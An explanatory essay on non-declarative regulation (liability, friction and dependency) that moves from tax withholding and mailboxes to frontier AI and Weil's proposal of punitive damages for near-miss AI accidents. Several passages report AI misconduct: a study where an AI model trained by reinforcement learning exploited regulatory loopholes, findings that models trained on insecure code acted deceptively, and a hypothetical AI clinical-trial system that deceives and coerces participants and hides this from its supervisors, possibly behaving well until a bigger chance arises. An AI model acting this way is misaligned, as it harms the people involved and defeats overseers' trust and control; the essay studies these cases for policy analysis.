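# Regulating complex technical systems through liability, friction and dependency

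## What does it mean to regulate without stating a rule?

Governments regulate conduct in two broad ways. They can state a rule in advance about what a party must or must not do, and punish those who break it. They can also make an act more or less expensive, or easier or harder to do, and let the party decide how to respond. The United States uses both methods to collect income tax, so it is a convenient example for comparing them.

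Everyone with taxable income is subject to the same stated rule, which is to declare it and pay the tax owed. For a self-employed plumber who takes cash, little enforces that rule except the chance of an audit. For a nurse on a hospital payroll, the hospital takes the estimated tax out of each paycheck and sends it to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, with a record of what she earned. Tax officials call the deduction "withholding" and the record "information reporting". Savings interest falls between these two cases because banks report it to the IRS but do not normally withhold tax from it.

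IRS auditors examine a sample of returns and compare the income people declared with the income they should have declared. According to the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Years 2020 and 2021* (2023), taxpayers misreport 1 percent of income when payers both withhold tax and report the income, 6 percent when payers report it but don't withhold, and 55 percent when there is little or no reporting. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a fiscal policy group, notes in *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022* that income with little or no reporting accounts for $179 billion of the $381 billion that individuals were projected to underpay through underreporting that year.

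These are still the latest official percentages, but they come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016. The IRS (2024) largely carried the behaviour found in those audits forward when it projected a gap of $696 billion between the tax that people and firms owed for 2022 and the tax they paid on time. Barry Johnson, who helped to direct the IRS research that produced the estimates, writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the update due in autumn 2025 is late. The pattern has lasted for decades, though. *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior*, by the legal scholar Edward Cheng (2006), collects IRS estimates for 1985, 1988 and 1992. In those years, evasion and error cost the Treasury less than 1 percent of the tax due on wages, 2 to 3 percent on interest, 7 to 10 percent on dividends and roughly a third on the income of farmers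 and other sole proprietors.

This evidence is observational. A sole proprietor declares income after expenses, so he can get the expenses wrong too, and people who want to hide income may choose to work for themselves. Some of the gap between 1 percent and 55 percent must come from differences like these. Countries that introduced withholding provide better evidence of a causal effect, since Cheng reports that compliance then improved dramatically. Selection seems unlikely to explain most of the gap, but we can't tell from the tax figures alone how much it explains.

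Recent cuts at the IRS show how small a part audits play in ordinary tax collection. CBS News reported in *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* that audits brought in $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025, down from $10 billion a year earlier, while the agency was losing thousands of enforcement workers. Total federal tax receipts rose 4.2 percent over the same year, to $5.3 trillion, so nearly all the money came in without an audit, and audits accounted for about a tenth of one percent. That share understates the value of audits, because they also deter evasion by people who are never audited. Some of the drop in audit revenue may also reverse as open cases close.

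### Fiat and structure

Cheng distinguishes two kinds of law, using tax as his main success story. Under "fiat", a legislature announces a prohibition or a standard of conduct, and police, prosecutors or sometimes private litigants enforce it after someone breaks it. Under "structure", the legislature sets up a mechanism or procedure that makes the unwanted act less profitable or more troublesome in the first place.

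His example is a mailbox. Suppose the post office collected outgoing letters in open wicker baskets, and nosy neighbours regularly took them out and read them. Stealing mail is already a federal crime, so a legislature relying on fiat would raise the penalty or ask for more policing. With so many baskets and curious neighbours, the police could do little more than watch a few baskets and make an example of whoever they caught. Americans instead use a steel box with a hinged opening, which hardly anyone tries to get into because it isn't worth the trouble.

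The steel box reduces theft in two ways. First, a thief who has to stand in the street picking a lock is easier to catch than one who reaches into a basket. Cheng calls measures that help enforcement in this way Type I structure; surveillance cameras and shop alarms are other examples. Second, the box stops casual theft outright, even without police nearby, because few people have the tools or skill to open it. Cheng calls this Type II structure, but concedes that the two types are ends of a continuum and that one measure can belong to both.

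In the tax system, information reporting is Type I. A taxpayer can still leave interest off her return, but the bank has already reported the amount to the IRS. Cheng places withholding, with some hesitation, in Type II. The Treasury already holds the money, so a worker who wants to evade tax must actively commit fraud to get it back, and people are more reluctant to falsify a record than to omit something from it.

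Cheng's case for structure is strongest for minor offenses committed by large numbers of otherwise law-abiding people. Police cannot watch them all, and harsh penalties for a few unlucky offenders strike most people as unjust. Research he reviews suggests that the certainty of detection deters far more than the severity of punishment. A steel mailbox hinders everybody equally and leaves the police with only the determined thieves, who are few enough to pursue. Part of the idea comes from situational crime prevention, a movement that criminologists in the British Home Office started in the 1970s and 1980s after changes in policing and punishment had failed to reduce crime. Its followers look for ways to make crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. One of their examples is the New York bus system, where robberies fell once passengers paid with tokens and drivers carried less cash.

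Cheng still sees a need for fiat alongside structure. Someone with an acetylene torch can still open the mailbox, so the criminal law remains necessary. Some conduct also can't be regulated through a central institution. A city that wants homeowners to shovel snow off their sidewalks, for example, has to address the homeowners themselves. Cheng regards it as an open empirical question whether people who meet a physical barrier in some places stop policing themselves in others.

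### Law, norms, markets and architecture

Cheng's other source is internet law, particularly the work of Lawrence Lessig, who argued that the software architecture of cyberspace regulates its users as effectively as statutes do. Lessig counted four regulators of behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. All four affect a driver who is thinking of speeding. The state may fine him, his passengers may object, fuel and insurance cost money, and the bends in the road or the power of the engine limit how fast he can go.

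Harry Surden (2007) points out in *Structural Rights in Privacy* that markets, norms, law, and physical and technical barriers all impose costs on behavior. Markets charge a price, norms impose social costs, law threatens a sanction, and barriers take effort or equipment to overcome. Law is therefore one of several ways to regulate, and policymakers can often choose among them or combine them. A landowner, for example, can rely on the law of trespass, put up a fence, or do both.

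The standard economic model of law-breaking, which Surden also describes, makes the comparison more exact. A person breaks a rule when the benefit *b* exceeds the expected penalty, which is the probability *p* of detection and conviction multiplied by the sanction *F*. Adding a term *c* for the effort that the act itself requires, the person goes ahead if

*b* > *pF* + *c*.

In an invented example, someone can gain $1,000 by hiding income, faces a 2 percent chance of detection and would pay a penalty of $10,000 if caught. The expected penalty is $200, so with *c* at zero he hides the income. A reporting requirement that raises the chance of detection to 50 percent raises the expected penalty to $5,000, which is enough to stop him. A withholding system would also stop him, even with *p* at zero, if he could beat it only by forging payroll records and the forgery would take $1,500 worth of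 time and trouble. The reporting requirement is Cheng's Type I and the withholding system is his Type II. In the formula, a legislature could get the same result as better detection by multiplying the fine by twenty-five, but the research on certainty and severity gives reason to doubt that real offenders would respond the same way.

Surden, unlike Cheng, distinguishes explicit constraints from latent ones. He prefers the word "structure" to "architecture" because architecture suggests a designer, and many of the barriers that society relies on never had one. An explicit constraint, such as a fence or the encryption on a computer file, is one that someone put in place to keep others out. A latent constraint is a by-product of the state of technology. Surden's main example is the paper court record. Court files in the United States have long been open to the public, and many contain bank details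 or social security numbers. To find them, a stranger had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for the right boxes and read through hundreds or thousands of pages. Such searches were legal, but the effort involved kept them rare. No legislature chose that protection, and few people noticed it until courts began to put searchable documents online.

When they work well, both explicit and latent constraints stop an act before it happens and need nobody to enforce them, whereas anyone willing to risk the sanction can break a law. Both also stop protecting people, often suddenly, when something makes them easier to get past. Latent constraints are more vulnerable because nobody is responsible for maintaining them. Surden compares their loss to the repeal of a privacy statute, except that nobody debates or votes on the loss.

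### Liability, friction and dependency

Three instruments for changing conduct in this indirect way recur across very different industries.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. A firm that expects to pay for a harm has a reason to prevent it, and the firm can choose how.

Friction is the time, effort, money or identification that an act requires, and it corresponds to *c* in the formula. Examples include waiting periods and forms that require proof of identity. Friction is latent when nobody designed it but society relies on it to keep an act rare, as with the paper court records.

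Dependency is a party's need for an input or service that it cannot quickly replace. A regulator can use dependency as an instrument by setting conditions on the supply. Tax withholding works partly this way. A nurse can hardly draw her salary except through the hospital's payroll, so a deduction made there reaches her whether or not she cooperates. A plumber has many customers and depends on none of them, which is one reason he is much harder to tax.

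"Non-declarative" describes these three instruments, but it is not a settled term in law or economics. It covers measures that change how burdensome an act is for a party, or what the act makes possible, without telling that party how to act. Scholars have studied the same measures under several other names, including structural law, regulation by design and tort deterrence (a tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue). The opposite of a non-declarative instrument is an instruction. An instruction can be a stated rule, such as a speed limit, or a principle, such as "be safe", which names an aim but leaves the means open.

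The label differs from Cheng's "structure" because it includes liability. Structure acts before the event, while liability, like a fine, takes effect afterwards. A thief who has never heard of the postal laws still cannot get into the mailbox, but liability changes a firm's behaviour only if the firm knows about it. Liability still belongs with friction and dependency because it lets the party concerned choose how to act.

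### Where the line falls

A speed limit is a stated rule, and on American highways a weak one. Cheng cites counts on the New Jersey Turnpike in July 1993 in which between zero and 5.8 percent of drivers kept to it. A speed hump slows drivers without stating a rule, because they want to avoid a jolt and possibly a damaged suspension. It works even when no police are nearby. The hump is also cruder than the limit, since it delays ambulances as much as speeding drivers. Surden warns that physical constraints tend to block harmless or useful conduct along with the bad. Laws also stop some safe driving, as he notes, but a police officer can wave an ambulance through. A speed limiter in the car's own computer, another of Surden's examples, goes further than the hump because a driver who cannot get around it cannot choose to speed.

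A speed hump communicates something, particularly with a warning sign in front of it, but it would still slow traffic if the sign fell over.

Liability is harder to classify because it comes in two forms. Under negligence, a party pays only if it took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. For example, a quarry that blasts rock near a village might sometimes break windows. A court applying negligence has to decide what a reasonable quarry would have done. If it decides that a reasonable quarry would cover the charge with heavy mats, a quarry that breaks a window has to pay only if it didn't use them. The court has in effect told quarries to use mats. Cheng therefore counts standards of conduct that private plaintiffs enforce through tort suits as a form of fiat.

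Under strict liability the quarry pays for the window in either case, and no court has to decide whether it should have used mats. The owner can compare the price of mats with the price of the glass, and can also consider smaller explosive charges, fewer blasts or buying the nearest house. Only payment is compulsory. Strict liability is therefore the clearer example of a non-declarative instrument. Negligence is mixed. It starts as a principle ("take reasonable care") and becomes something close to a stated rule as judgments accumulate, although the sanction is still payment for harm.

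The third case concerns intermediaries. US law requires banks to report the interest they pay to depositors. This is a stated rule for the bank, but it gives the depositor no new instruction, since she already had to declare her interest. It makes the IRS more likely to notice if she does not. Tax withholding similarly orders a hospital to deduct tax from a nurse's pay, which constrains the nurse without giving her an instruction.

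Whether an instrument is declarative therefore depends on which party is considered. Most designed friction begins with a command to someone. Somebody told the highway authority to build the speed hump, and somebody told the post office to buy steel boxes. A full description of a measure must identify both who receives the instruction and who faces the constraint, because a measure that seems free of rules to one party may impose burdensome rules on another. Latent friction is the exception, because nobody commanded it.

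Governments can more easily command employers and banks than their workers and depositors, because employers and banks are fewer, have known addresses, and have much to lose by defying the government. But these intermediaries do not always comply. Cheng notes that some employers fail to withhold tax, keep the money they have withheld, or help their staff to understate what they earn. Intermediaries can also lobby for repeal, as the financial industry did after Congress imposed withholding on interest and dividends in 1982. Congress repealed the measure the following year. The banks were free to complain about the burden on themselves, whereas individual tax evaders could hardly have lobbied openly for the right to evade. The people whom such a measure constrains may not realise that it exists, which is the basis for the main objection to it on grounds of liberty and open government.

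The same questions now arise for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A law requiring cloud companies to identify any customer renting very large amounts of computing power would be a stated rule for the cloud companies and friction for the developers. A law that made developers pay for any harm their models caused would let them choose their own precautions.

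Models of this kind are complex technical systems. A system is complex here if its parts interact so closely that nobody can predict the behaviour of the whole by studying the parts one at a time. Examples include a nuclear power station and an AI model in combination with its users and the software it operates. A regulator may not know in advance which act to forbid in such a system, whereas anyone can see what goes wrong with a simple object like a wicker basket and write a rule against it.

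## Why might stated rules fail in complex technical systems?

People who doubt that stated rules can govern complex systems usually make four claims. Regulators know less about the system than the companies they regulate do. Harm often comes from interactions that nobody thought to write a rule about. Companies adapt to the wording of a rule and ignore its purpose. Technology changes faster than legislatures and agencies can rewrite the rules. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and some of it counts just as much against liability, friction and dependency.

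### Accidents that come from interaction

The idea that harm comes from interactions owes most to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, five years after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Perrow described technical systems by two properties. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see at the time. It has tight coupling if its steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack for stopping the process or improvising. A university is interactively complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department seldom does serious damage to another. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will sometimes combine into a serious accident however careful the staff are, which is why he called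 such accidents "normal".

A British power cut shows both properties. Lightning struck the electricity network on a Friday afternoon in August 2019. The transmission system responded as its engineers had intended, and more than a million customers lost power for about 45 minutes. Hospitals, water companies and an oil refinery recovered quickly, but the outage tripped the control systems of 60 commuter trains, half of which could not be restarted until a technician arrived. Staff evacuated 23 trains, operators cancelled 371, and major London stations closed for several hours during the rush hour. Judge and Elahi use the incident in *Regulation fit-for-complexity* to illustrate how a failure in one system spreads into others.

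In Perrow's terms, the unplanned interaction was between a power grid and a fleet of trains, which have different regulators. The coupling was tight because a stopped train blocks the line behind it, and a commuter railway has almost no spare capacity at five o'clock on a Friday. A 45-minute power cut could therefore disrupt travel for several hours. The same power cut affected the hospitals, but they presumably had more slack, such as back-up generators.

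Perrow's argument is much stronger against rules that prescribe particular precautions than against rules that prescribe a result. With hindsight, anyone could write a rule requiring the right precaution against this accident, but beforehand somebody would have had to think of this particular combination among a great many. A system of only 100 components has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, and no inspector can check them all. But a law requiring every train to restart without a technician within ten minutes of a power interruption would have applied whether the cause was lightning, a failed power station or a severed cable.

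Perrow also saw a conflict in what such systems require of the people who run them. Tight coupling requires staff to follow drilled procedures without debate, while interactive complexity requires them to be free to improvise when events don't match the procedure. An organisation can't easily demand both. Adding safety devices may not help, since each new device can interact with the other parts.

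Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, apply similar reasoning to AI. Many companies build their products on a few large models, so a defect in one model can appear in every product built on it. Defects can also spread in unexpected ways within a model. Kolt and colleagues cite research in which models that produced insecure code also tended to give malicious advice and act deceptively in unrelated settings. A regulator who banned insecure code would probably not have anticipated this link. The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", which Kolt and colleagues argue largely leaves out harms that cascade unpredictably from one system to another.

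Their best evidence of cascades comes from power and telecommunications networks, and most of their AI cases are hypothetical. Rules have also worked well in some complicated settings. Judge and Elahi think formal rules are poorly suited to complexity, but they still credit regulation with cleaner air and water and safer food, work and travel.

### Ignorance on one side or on both

Regulators currently know less than frontier developers. Developers employ many of the leading AI safety researchers, pay them far more than other institutions can, and give them unrestricted access to the models, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *From Principles to Rules*.

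This kind of gap can narrow. A legislature can order companies to keep records and report incidents, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, and an agency can hire experts. Officials who understand a hazard can write detailed instructions about it. American biosafety guidance sorts biological agents into levels and prescribes containment measures for each, down to where a laboratory should put the handwashing sink. The guidance could draw on long experience of handling the organisms. Anthropic later modeled its AI Safety Levels on this scheme.

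Ignorance that both sides share is harder to remedy. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's error on its training task will fall as developers add data and computing power, but they cannot reliably predict which practical tasks it will be able to do. Kolt and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to remain beyond AI for several years. OpenAI's o3 soon solved more than a quarter of them, up from 2 percent for earlier models, and later models have solved many more.

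If developers know how to prevent a harm and regulators don't, it makes sense to let developers choose the precautions. But if nobody knows how, letting developers choose doesn't supply the missing knowledge, although it may give them a reason to look for it.

### Complying with the wording

Companies were adapting to the wording of rules long before AI. *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), by the legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, discusses how British companies kept debt out of their published accounts. The law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts, and it defined "subsidiary" precisely. Lawyers and accountants responded by designing companies that the parent controlled in practice but that fell just outside the definition. McBarnet and Whelan called this "creative compliance".

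They also doubted that precise rules are as predictable as their defenders claim. When a well-advised company contests a definition, nobody knows which reading will prevail until a court or regulator decides, so part of the rule's content is settled only after the event, much as it is with a principle. They did not think broad principles were an easy solution either, because companies press for guidance on what a principle means and that guidance turns into new rules.

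Some companies evade rules by breaking them outright rather than through creative compliance. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel cars as a stark case of gaming. Software in the cars recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. But American law already prohibited such software, so Volkswagen broke a stated rule, and it paid heavily once investigators found out. Volkswagen hid the fraud for years, which is a reason to improve detection but little evidence about whether emissions limits are a good idea.

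AI may make genuine loopholes much easier to find. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) collected 32 real regulations in which people had found loopholes that the authorities later closed. They removed the amendments that closed the loopholes and built a simulated setting around each original text. They then trained a language model in these settings by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a higher score. The score measured how well the model's plans did under the regulation, and nobody told the model to look for loopholes. When a plan exploited one, the researchers added a patch to close it and continued training.

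On average, the model's plans exploited the weaknesses behind 61 percent of the historical amendments. Four other models reached 46 to 52 percent after the same training. Liu and colleagues ran five settings for ten times as long, and new loopholes kept accumulating despite the patches. Later plans often reused the same trick, reworded to fit the patch better.

The 61 percent figure calls for some caution. A second language model both simulated the institutions and judged whether a plan matched an amendment, although human checkers agreed with its judgments about matches in 93 of 100 sampled cases. The researchers did not test the most capable commercial models. The loopholes came from news reports, forums and policy documents, so some may have been in the model's original training text. Repeated searching without further training recovered 43 to 54 percent, which is consistent with that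 explanation. On invented regulations with planted loopholes, the trained model found about 52 percent, no better than the best untrained method. Liu and colleagues regard their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of economic damage. They add that legislators could use the same process to test a draft rule before it takes effect, with human experts checking the loopholes it finds.

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates a market of 80 firms and varies how precisely they can read a legal limit. When the limit was clear and machine-readable rather than vague, the share of firms operating just inside it rose from 37 to 41 percent, and consumer harm rose from 0.175 to 0.202 on the model's own scale. Updating the limit periodically reduced harm only to 0.194. Adding random variation in audits and a check on actual harm brought it down to 0.177, close to its level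 under the vague rule, and the check on harm accounted for most of that reduction. The results depend on the assumption that firms copy profitable strategies more readily when rules are clear, and the simulation contains no data on real firms.

### How long a rule lasts

Legislators can close a loophole once they notice it, but they are often slow. A 1984 American law on generic medicines let brand-name manufacturers delay a competitor's approval for 30 months by suing over a patent, and manufacturers could obtain several such delays in a row. Congress did not limit them to one delay until 2003. In 2013 the Supreme Court allowed antitrust challenges against manufacturers who paid rivals to stay off the market. As of 2026, bills against other delaying tactics have still not passed.

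Rules for AI can become outdated quickly. According to Kolt and colleagues, the computing power used to train a model grew four- to fivefold a year on average between 2010 and 2024. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question. A rule that identified dangerous models only by the computing power used in training would miss this second kind of improvement. Governments can also revoke rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed reporting duties for models more advanced than any that then existed, and President Trump revoked it fifteen months later.

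The short life of rules matters because rules are expensive to write. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow focuses on the costs of rules and principles, which lawyers usually call "standards". He argues that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide much of what a principle requires afterwards. A rule therefore costs more to write, but a principle costs more each time a company needs advice about it or a court has to apply it.

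A simplified version of the comparison uses *R* for the extra cost of writing the rule, *e* for the extra cost of each case under a principle, and *n* for the number of cases while the rule lasts. The rule is cheaper if

*n* × *e* > *R*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the rule costs $2 million more to write than the principle, but each case costs $10,000 less under the rule. The savings cover the extra cost of writing the rule after 200 cases. That takes 20 cases a year if the rule lasts ten years, but 200 if the technology makes it obsolete after one. Kaplow also saw an advantage in rules that the formula leaves out, which is that people can find out more cheaply what a rule requires and so are more likely to act on it.

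Frontier developers' decisions about releasing new models are better suited to a principle, because only a handful of companies make them, a few times a year, and each decision raises different questions. Reports to a regulator are frequent and similar, so a rule about what they must contain would soon save more work than it took to write.

### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues, mostly from the Centre for the Governance of AI, want legislators to begin with principles and move towards rules as knowledge grows. At first the law might require that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" and set specific rules only for the few matters that people already understand, such as the categories of information developers should report.

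They propose that others oversee how developers apply the principle. Before releasing a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a report that uses evidence to argue that the system is safe enough. Independent evaluators would test models for dangerous capabilities, and some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Governments would have to build expertise quickly. As good practices emerged and regulators learned to recognise them, the law could prescribe more of them directly.

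Schuett and colleagues base their proposal on seven assumptions. The first four are that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are immature, that regulators lack expertise, and that developers are best placed to invent better practices. The other three are that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, that developers can bear legal uncertainty, and that regulators can assess a company's precautions more easily than prescribe them. They concede that if any of these assumptions is wrong, relying more on rules may be better. They also acknowledge that the conflict of interest could support either approach, since a company that would abuse the freedom a principle gives it might also exploit gaps in a rule.

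Much depends on the claim that assessing precautions is easier than prescribing them. This is plausible in general, just as a teacher can often mark an essay she could not have written. But a regulator who reads a safety case relies on evidence that the developer selected, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established best practice for testing dangerous capabilities. The regulator may therefore find it hard to tell a good safety case from a merely persuasive one.

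American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules and later became more principle-based. The government could start with rules because it had in-house experts to write them. Whether it is better to start with rules or principles seems to depend on how much the state knows when it begins, and it began with little knowledge of frontier AI.

Kolt and colleagues also favour open-ended principles over detailed rules, and they want regulators to act before the evidence is complete. They compare AI risks to an epidemic, in which closing borders can work early on but may achieve nothing later. If a harm doubled every week, a regulator who waited four weeks would face sixteen times as much harm, while four weeks of safeguards might cost only four times as much as one week. The comparison holds only for harms that spread this way. For other harms, acting early on thin evidence may give up more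 than it saves, which is the standard objection to precautionary regulation.

### The same problems for liability, friction and dependency

Each alternative to stated rules has some of these difficulties too. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that every regulatory intervention changes the system it enters. Companies adjust their behaviour in response, and harm may move to where regulators see less of it. The argument is about laws that sort AI systems into risk categories, and Paz offers no data for it, but the reasoning applies equally well to damages awards and waiting periods.

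Liability works well even when the regulator knows less than the company, because the company chooses its own precautions. It also goes out of date slowly, since a duty to pay for harm does not depend on any particular technology. Interactions within a system are a more serious problem, because a court has to decide who caused a harm. Judge and Elahi warn that unpredictable cause and effect undermines the idea that the polluter pays. After the 2019 power cut, a stranded passenger could have blamed the grid, the train's manufacturer or the company that ran it. A developer also will not take precautions against a harm it cannot foresee, even if it knows that it would have to pay. Finally, damages are paid after the event, which is too late for a harm that doubles every week.

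Companies can game liability as well. Paz expects them to push risk onto customers and intermediaries or move activities to other jurisdictions. Liu and colleagues found that raising the penalties in their simulations as much as twentyfold delayed the first loophole, but the model could still find most of them eventually. This finding probably applies more to fines than to damages. A plan that stays within the wording of a rule may avoid a fine of any size, whereas a court awarding damages starts from the injury.

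Friction has one clear advantage in a tightly coupled system, because a delay between steps gives people a chance to notice a mistake. But whoever designs the delay still has to know which act to slow down, and people will look for a quicker route. New technology can also remove friction without anyone deciding to, as online access did with the paper court records Surden described.

Regulating through dependency requires a regulator to identify an input that companies cannot replace, but companies have a strong incentive to find a substitute. If the conditions on supply depend on a stated threshold, the supplier can design around it, as chipmakers have done with export limits. Dependency works best when everyone relies on very few suppliers, but a single defect or outage can then spread to everyone at once.

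## How does liability change what a company does, and does it make industries safer?

Economists say liability deters harm because a company that has to pay for the harm it causes will buy a safeguard if the safeguard costs less than the damages it can expect to avoid.

Suppose a company runs a system that has a 2 percent chance of causing $10 billion in harm, and a $50 million safeguard would cut that chance to 1 percent. The safeguard would reduce the damages the company expects to pay by $100 million (1 percent of $10 billion), so the company buys it.

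A company with only $3 billion in assets would instead decline to spend $50 million on the safeguard. It can't lose more than it has, so the safeguard saves it only 1 percent of $3 billion, or $30 million. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A company that could easily pay the $10 billion might also decline, because some victims never sue and others can't prove who harmed them. If the company expects a court to hold it liable only 40 percent of the time, the safeguard saves it $40 million, which is still less than the cost.

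In symbols, *s* is the cost of the safeguard, *d* the reduction in the probability of harm, *H* the size of the harm, *A* the company's assets and *q* the chance that a court makes the company pay if the harm occurs. The company buys the safeguard if

*s* < *q* × *d* × (the smaller of *H* and *A*).

Society gains from the safeguard whenever *s* is less than *d* × *H*. The two conditions match only if the company is certain to be liable and can pay in full.

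Courts can make up for a low *q* by awarding more than the victims lost. If victims win 40 percent of the time, damages of $25 billion for a $10 billion harm bring the expected saving back to $100 million. This is the main economic argument for punitive damages, which are awards on top of compensation. Punitive damages don't help with a judgment-proof company, which can't pay even the original $10 billion.

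Limited assets also distort the choice between safeguards. Suppose a different safeguard left the chance of an accident at 2 percent but cut the harm from $10 billion to $4 billion. It would save society an expected $120 million but save the $3 billion company nothing, because either accident would bankrupt it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who studies liability for AI risks, applies this reasoning to AI in *Your AI Breaks It?*, pointing out that a developer facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

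### Negligence and strict liability

These calculations assume strict liability. Under negligence, a careful company pays no damages, and a court that weighed costs against benefits would treat the $50 million safeguard as part of reasonable care, since it prevents twice its cost in expected harm. The table shows what each company would expect to spend on the safeguard and damages together, assuming victims always sue and can prove their case.

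| Company's assets | Form of liability | Expected cost without safeguard | Expected cost with safeguard | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $10bn | Strict | $200m | $150m | Yes |
| Over $10bn | Negligence | $200m | $50m | Yes |
| $3bn | Strict | $60m | $80m | No |
| $3bn | Negligence | $60m | $50m | Yes |

Negligence gives the poorer company a stronger incentive to buy the safeguard than strict liability does. Buying it frees the company from all liability under negligence, but only halves its expected damages under strict liability. This advantage depends on the court knowing that the safeguard existed and noticing that the company lacked it. The advantage is real for well-understood precautions, and a stated rule requiring them would have much the same effect.

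Strict liability limits the amount of risky activity better than negligence does. Even with the safeguard, the system has a 1 percent chance of causing the harm, for an expected cost to other people of $100 million. Suppose the system would earn its owner $70 million after the cost of the safeguard and benefit nobody else. Under negligence, a careful company would launch it, because other people bear the remaining risk. Under strict liability, a company that could pay the damages would drop the system or look for a safer design.

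Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in a large SUV. A court applying negligence asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Weil expects courts to treat AI similarly, asking whether a developer carried out the usual tests but not whether it should have trained a model whose abilities it poorly understood.

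Strict liability also gives companies a reason to invent precautions. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that negligence liability pushes developers only towards well-established safety practices, which may not be good enough for AI. Under strict liability, a developer that found a better method would pay less in damages.

### Charging for near misses

Weil wants courts or legislatures to hold frontier developers strictly liable, as American law already does with people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. A government could in principle tax the risk instead, as some do with carbon emissions. But Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that nobody can measure an AI system's risk well enough beforehand to tax it. They expect courts will generally be able to trace a harm to a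 particular system afterwards. Climate change is the opposite case, because economists can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station.

Strict liability alone would not solve the judgment-proof problem. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. After the worst of them, there might be no courts left to hear a claim. He therefore proposes that courts make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been catastrophic.

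Suppose that releasing a model carries a 0.01 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $100 million, and a 1 percent chance of a lesser accident with the same underlying cause. If a court awards $10 billion in punitive damages after a lesser accident, the developer's expected payment is 1 percent of $10 billion, which is also $100 million. The award is a hundredth of the $1 trillion loss because the lesser accident is 100 times as likely as the catastrophe.

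Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. That amount is split among the participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

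This example leaves out the probability of the smaller accident. An award of $2 billion would make the company bear the full expected cost of the catastrophe only if the smaller accident and a successful lawsuit were certain. If there were a 1 percent chance that both happen, the award would have to be $200 billion.

### Do the premises hold?

The proposal still depends on what a developer can pay. A developer with $3 billion would pay at most $3 billion of a $10 billion award, so its expected cost for a $100 million risk would be only $30 million. Weil accepts this limit. He estimates that if there were 1,000 lesser accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover catastrophes up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there were only 10, they would probably not be enough for the most extreme risks. He would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more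 coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities, so that insurers could pay damages beyond the developer's own assets.

Nobody knows how many lesser accidents to expect for each catastrophe. Weil sees no strong reason to think lesser accidents will be rare. But he notes that a more capable system than the one in his clinical trial might behave well until it had a chance to do something more ambitious. If so, the most dangerous systems would give the fewest warnings, and the scheme would be least effective at deterring companies from building them.

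Developers might also find ways to prevent the lesser accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. The developer of the clinical-trial system could stop it from recruiting patients without reducing its tendency to deceive people. In the online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this could be a problem. He would set higher punitive damages for accidents that developers can prevent only by measures that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This is sensible, but the jury would have to estimate another difficult quantity.

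Even the jury's main estimate is difficult to make. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent instead of 0.01 percent, the $10 billion award would become $100 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on some estimate of how large the risk is, and that a jury at least sees how a particular system failed. That information is useful, but a regulator can often manage with a much rougher estimate. To justify a test that costs $1 million, the regulator only needs to know that the test prevents more than $1 million of expected harm.

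Two biases may also lead juries to inflate awards against developers of a new technology. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) reviews research on hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an injury that someone should have seen it coming. It also describes an experiment in which judges preferred older products with familiar hazards to newer products with uncertain risks, even when the newer ones were safer on average.

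Victims also have to prove who caused the harm. Weil thinks courts will usually be able to connect an AI system's actions with its developer, but he concedes that some harms are too indirect. Suppose one company publishes a model, rivals learn from it, and a competitor under pressure rushes out a dangerous system. The victims could hardly sue the first company, even though it added to the danger. Nobody could sue over election interference either. Even when the harm is direct, awards must be much larger if lawsuits are uncertain. If victims win only 40 percent of cases after a lesser accident, the $10 billion award has to rise to $25 billion.

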